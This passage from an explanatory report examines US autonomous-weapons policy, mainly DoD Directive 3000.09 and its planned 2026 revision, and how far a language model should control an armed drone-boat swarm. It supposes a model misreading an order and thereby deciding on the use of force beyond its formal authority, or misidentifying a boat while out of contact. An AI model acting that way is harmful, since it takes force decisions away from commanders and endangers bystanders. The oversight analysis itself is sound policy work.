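If the boats are armed, the main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon system will complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits consistent with "commander and operator intentions". If the system can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. When the radio is down, a boat can't get that input, so it must end the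 engagement.

The rule applies when a system detects that it can't keep to the operator's intentions. It offers less protection when the software has misinterpreted those intentions, because nothing then triggers it to stop. The directive addresses this indirectly by requiring interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that clearly show which actions the system will perform and which are left to the operator.

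The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. If an unarmed boat left its post because it misread the word "unless" in an order, a harbour could still be left without warning of an attack.

The directive also divides armed systems into two groups, and how the sample order is interpreted could decide which group the boats belong to. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous one can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A general class of targets doesn't count as a specific group. If the boats report the raider and an operator chooses to attack it, they are semi-autonomous. If they fire at whatever threat crosses Line Bravo, they are acting as an autonomous weapon system, because the operator has chosen only a class and a place.

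Three senior officials must generally approve autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised systems are exempt, including those that defend unmanned vessels against materiel targets (equipment, not people). Exempt systems must be designed so that operators can step in and stop an engagement, so a boat that has lost contact with its operators probably wouldn't qualify.

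Swarm Forge, an experiment held five days before the contest opened, shows how much the distinction depends on detail. One drone led three others in a strike on three simulated tanks. A narrator in the Pentagon's video said that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit", which on its own sounds like an autonomous weapon. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both statements can be true if the drone only located the tanks the operator had chosen, and the system would then be semi-autonomous.

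The 2023 wording may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks to American and allied troops if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop reports that he warned of friendly fire. The Patriot shootdowns make this a reasonable worry.

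Others are more concerned with the directive's definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating them without starting again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating a software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for the orchestrator because its makers could otherwise describe it as a user interface, even if its translation of an order determined what the boats fired at.

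Congress may also set rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. A Senate committee has approved detailed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but they may not pass. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon.

### How much to leave to a language model

According to two of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Some defence officials reportedly want to limit all generative AI to that role.

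The main argument for the limit is that the commander can check the model's translation before any boat moves, and conventional software with fixed constraints does the rest. A model that keeps making decisions during the mission can make mistakes when nobody is watching, and testers can't easily try everything it might do.

But if the model translates "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" as an instruction to attack, it has made a decision about the use of force despite having no formal authority over targets. That limit on its authority is useful only if the model has to leave such gaps in the order open and can't fill in a field that authorises force.

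Suppliers may also find it hard to insist on a limit. In January, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require vendors to accept any lawful use of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association. There is no conflict if translation is simply OpenAI's share of the work in these bids, but the requirement is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's position if the company means to restrict what the military may do with its models.

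The case for wider use is strongest when communications fail. Suppose a damaged ferry drifts across Line Bravo with people waving from the deck. Software with fixed criteria might classify it as a threat because it is large and doesn't answer the radio, or ignore it and keep saving battery. An onboard model that can interpret camera images might recognise that people need rescuing, which the commander would surely want to know. A model that only translates orders on shore can't help, because the translation is done before the ferry appears. The contest's designers want vehicles to adapt their plans to new information without stopping to ask, and general knowledge helps them do that.

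The same flexibility could lead a model to mistake a fishing boat for a raider, with nobody in contact to correct it. A reasonable compromise would be to let a model on board hold back or cancel an action that the commander has authorised, but never add one that uses force. In the ferry example, it could stop the boats from firing and send one of them to fetch help, if the commander had allowed for that. An enemy could exploit this by disguising a raider as a ferry in distress, but the commander can at least weigh that risk before the mission.

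The sprints could provide some of the evidence needed to settle the dispute. Testers could give each entrant pairs of orders, one clear and one faulty, as in AgentAbstain, and cut the radio partway through some missions. They could then compare a system that uses a language model only to translate orders with one that also uses it during the mission. A demonstration with only clear orders and a working radio would favour whichever system acts fastest.
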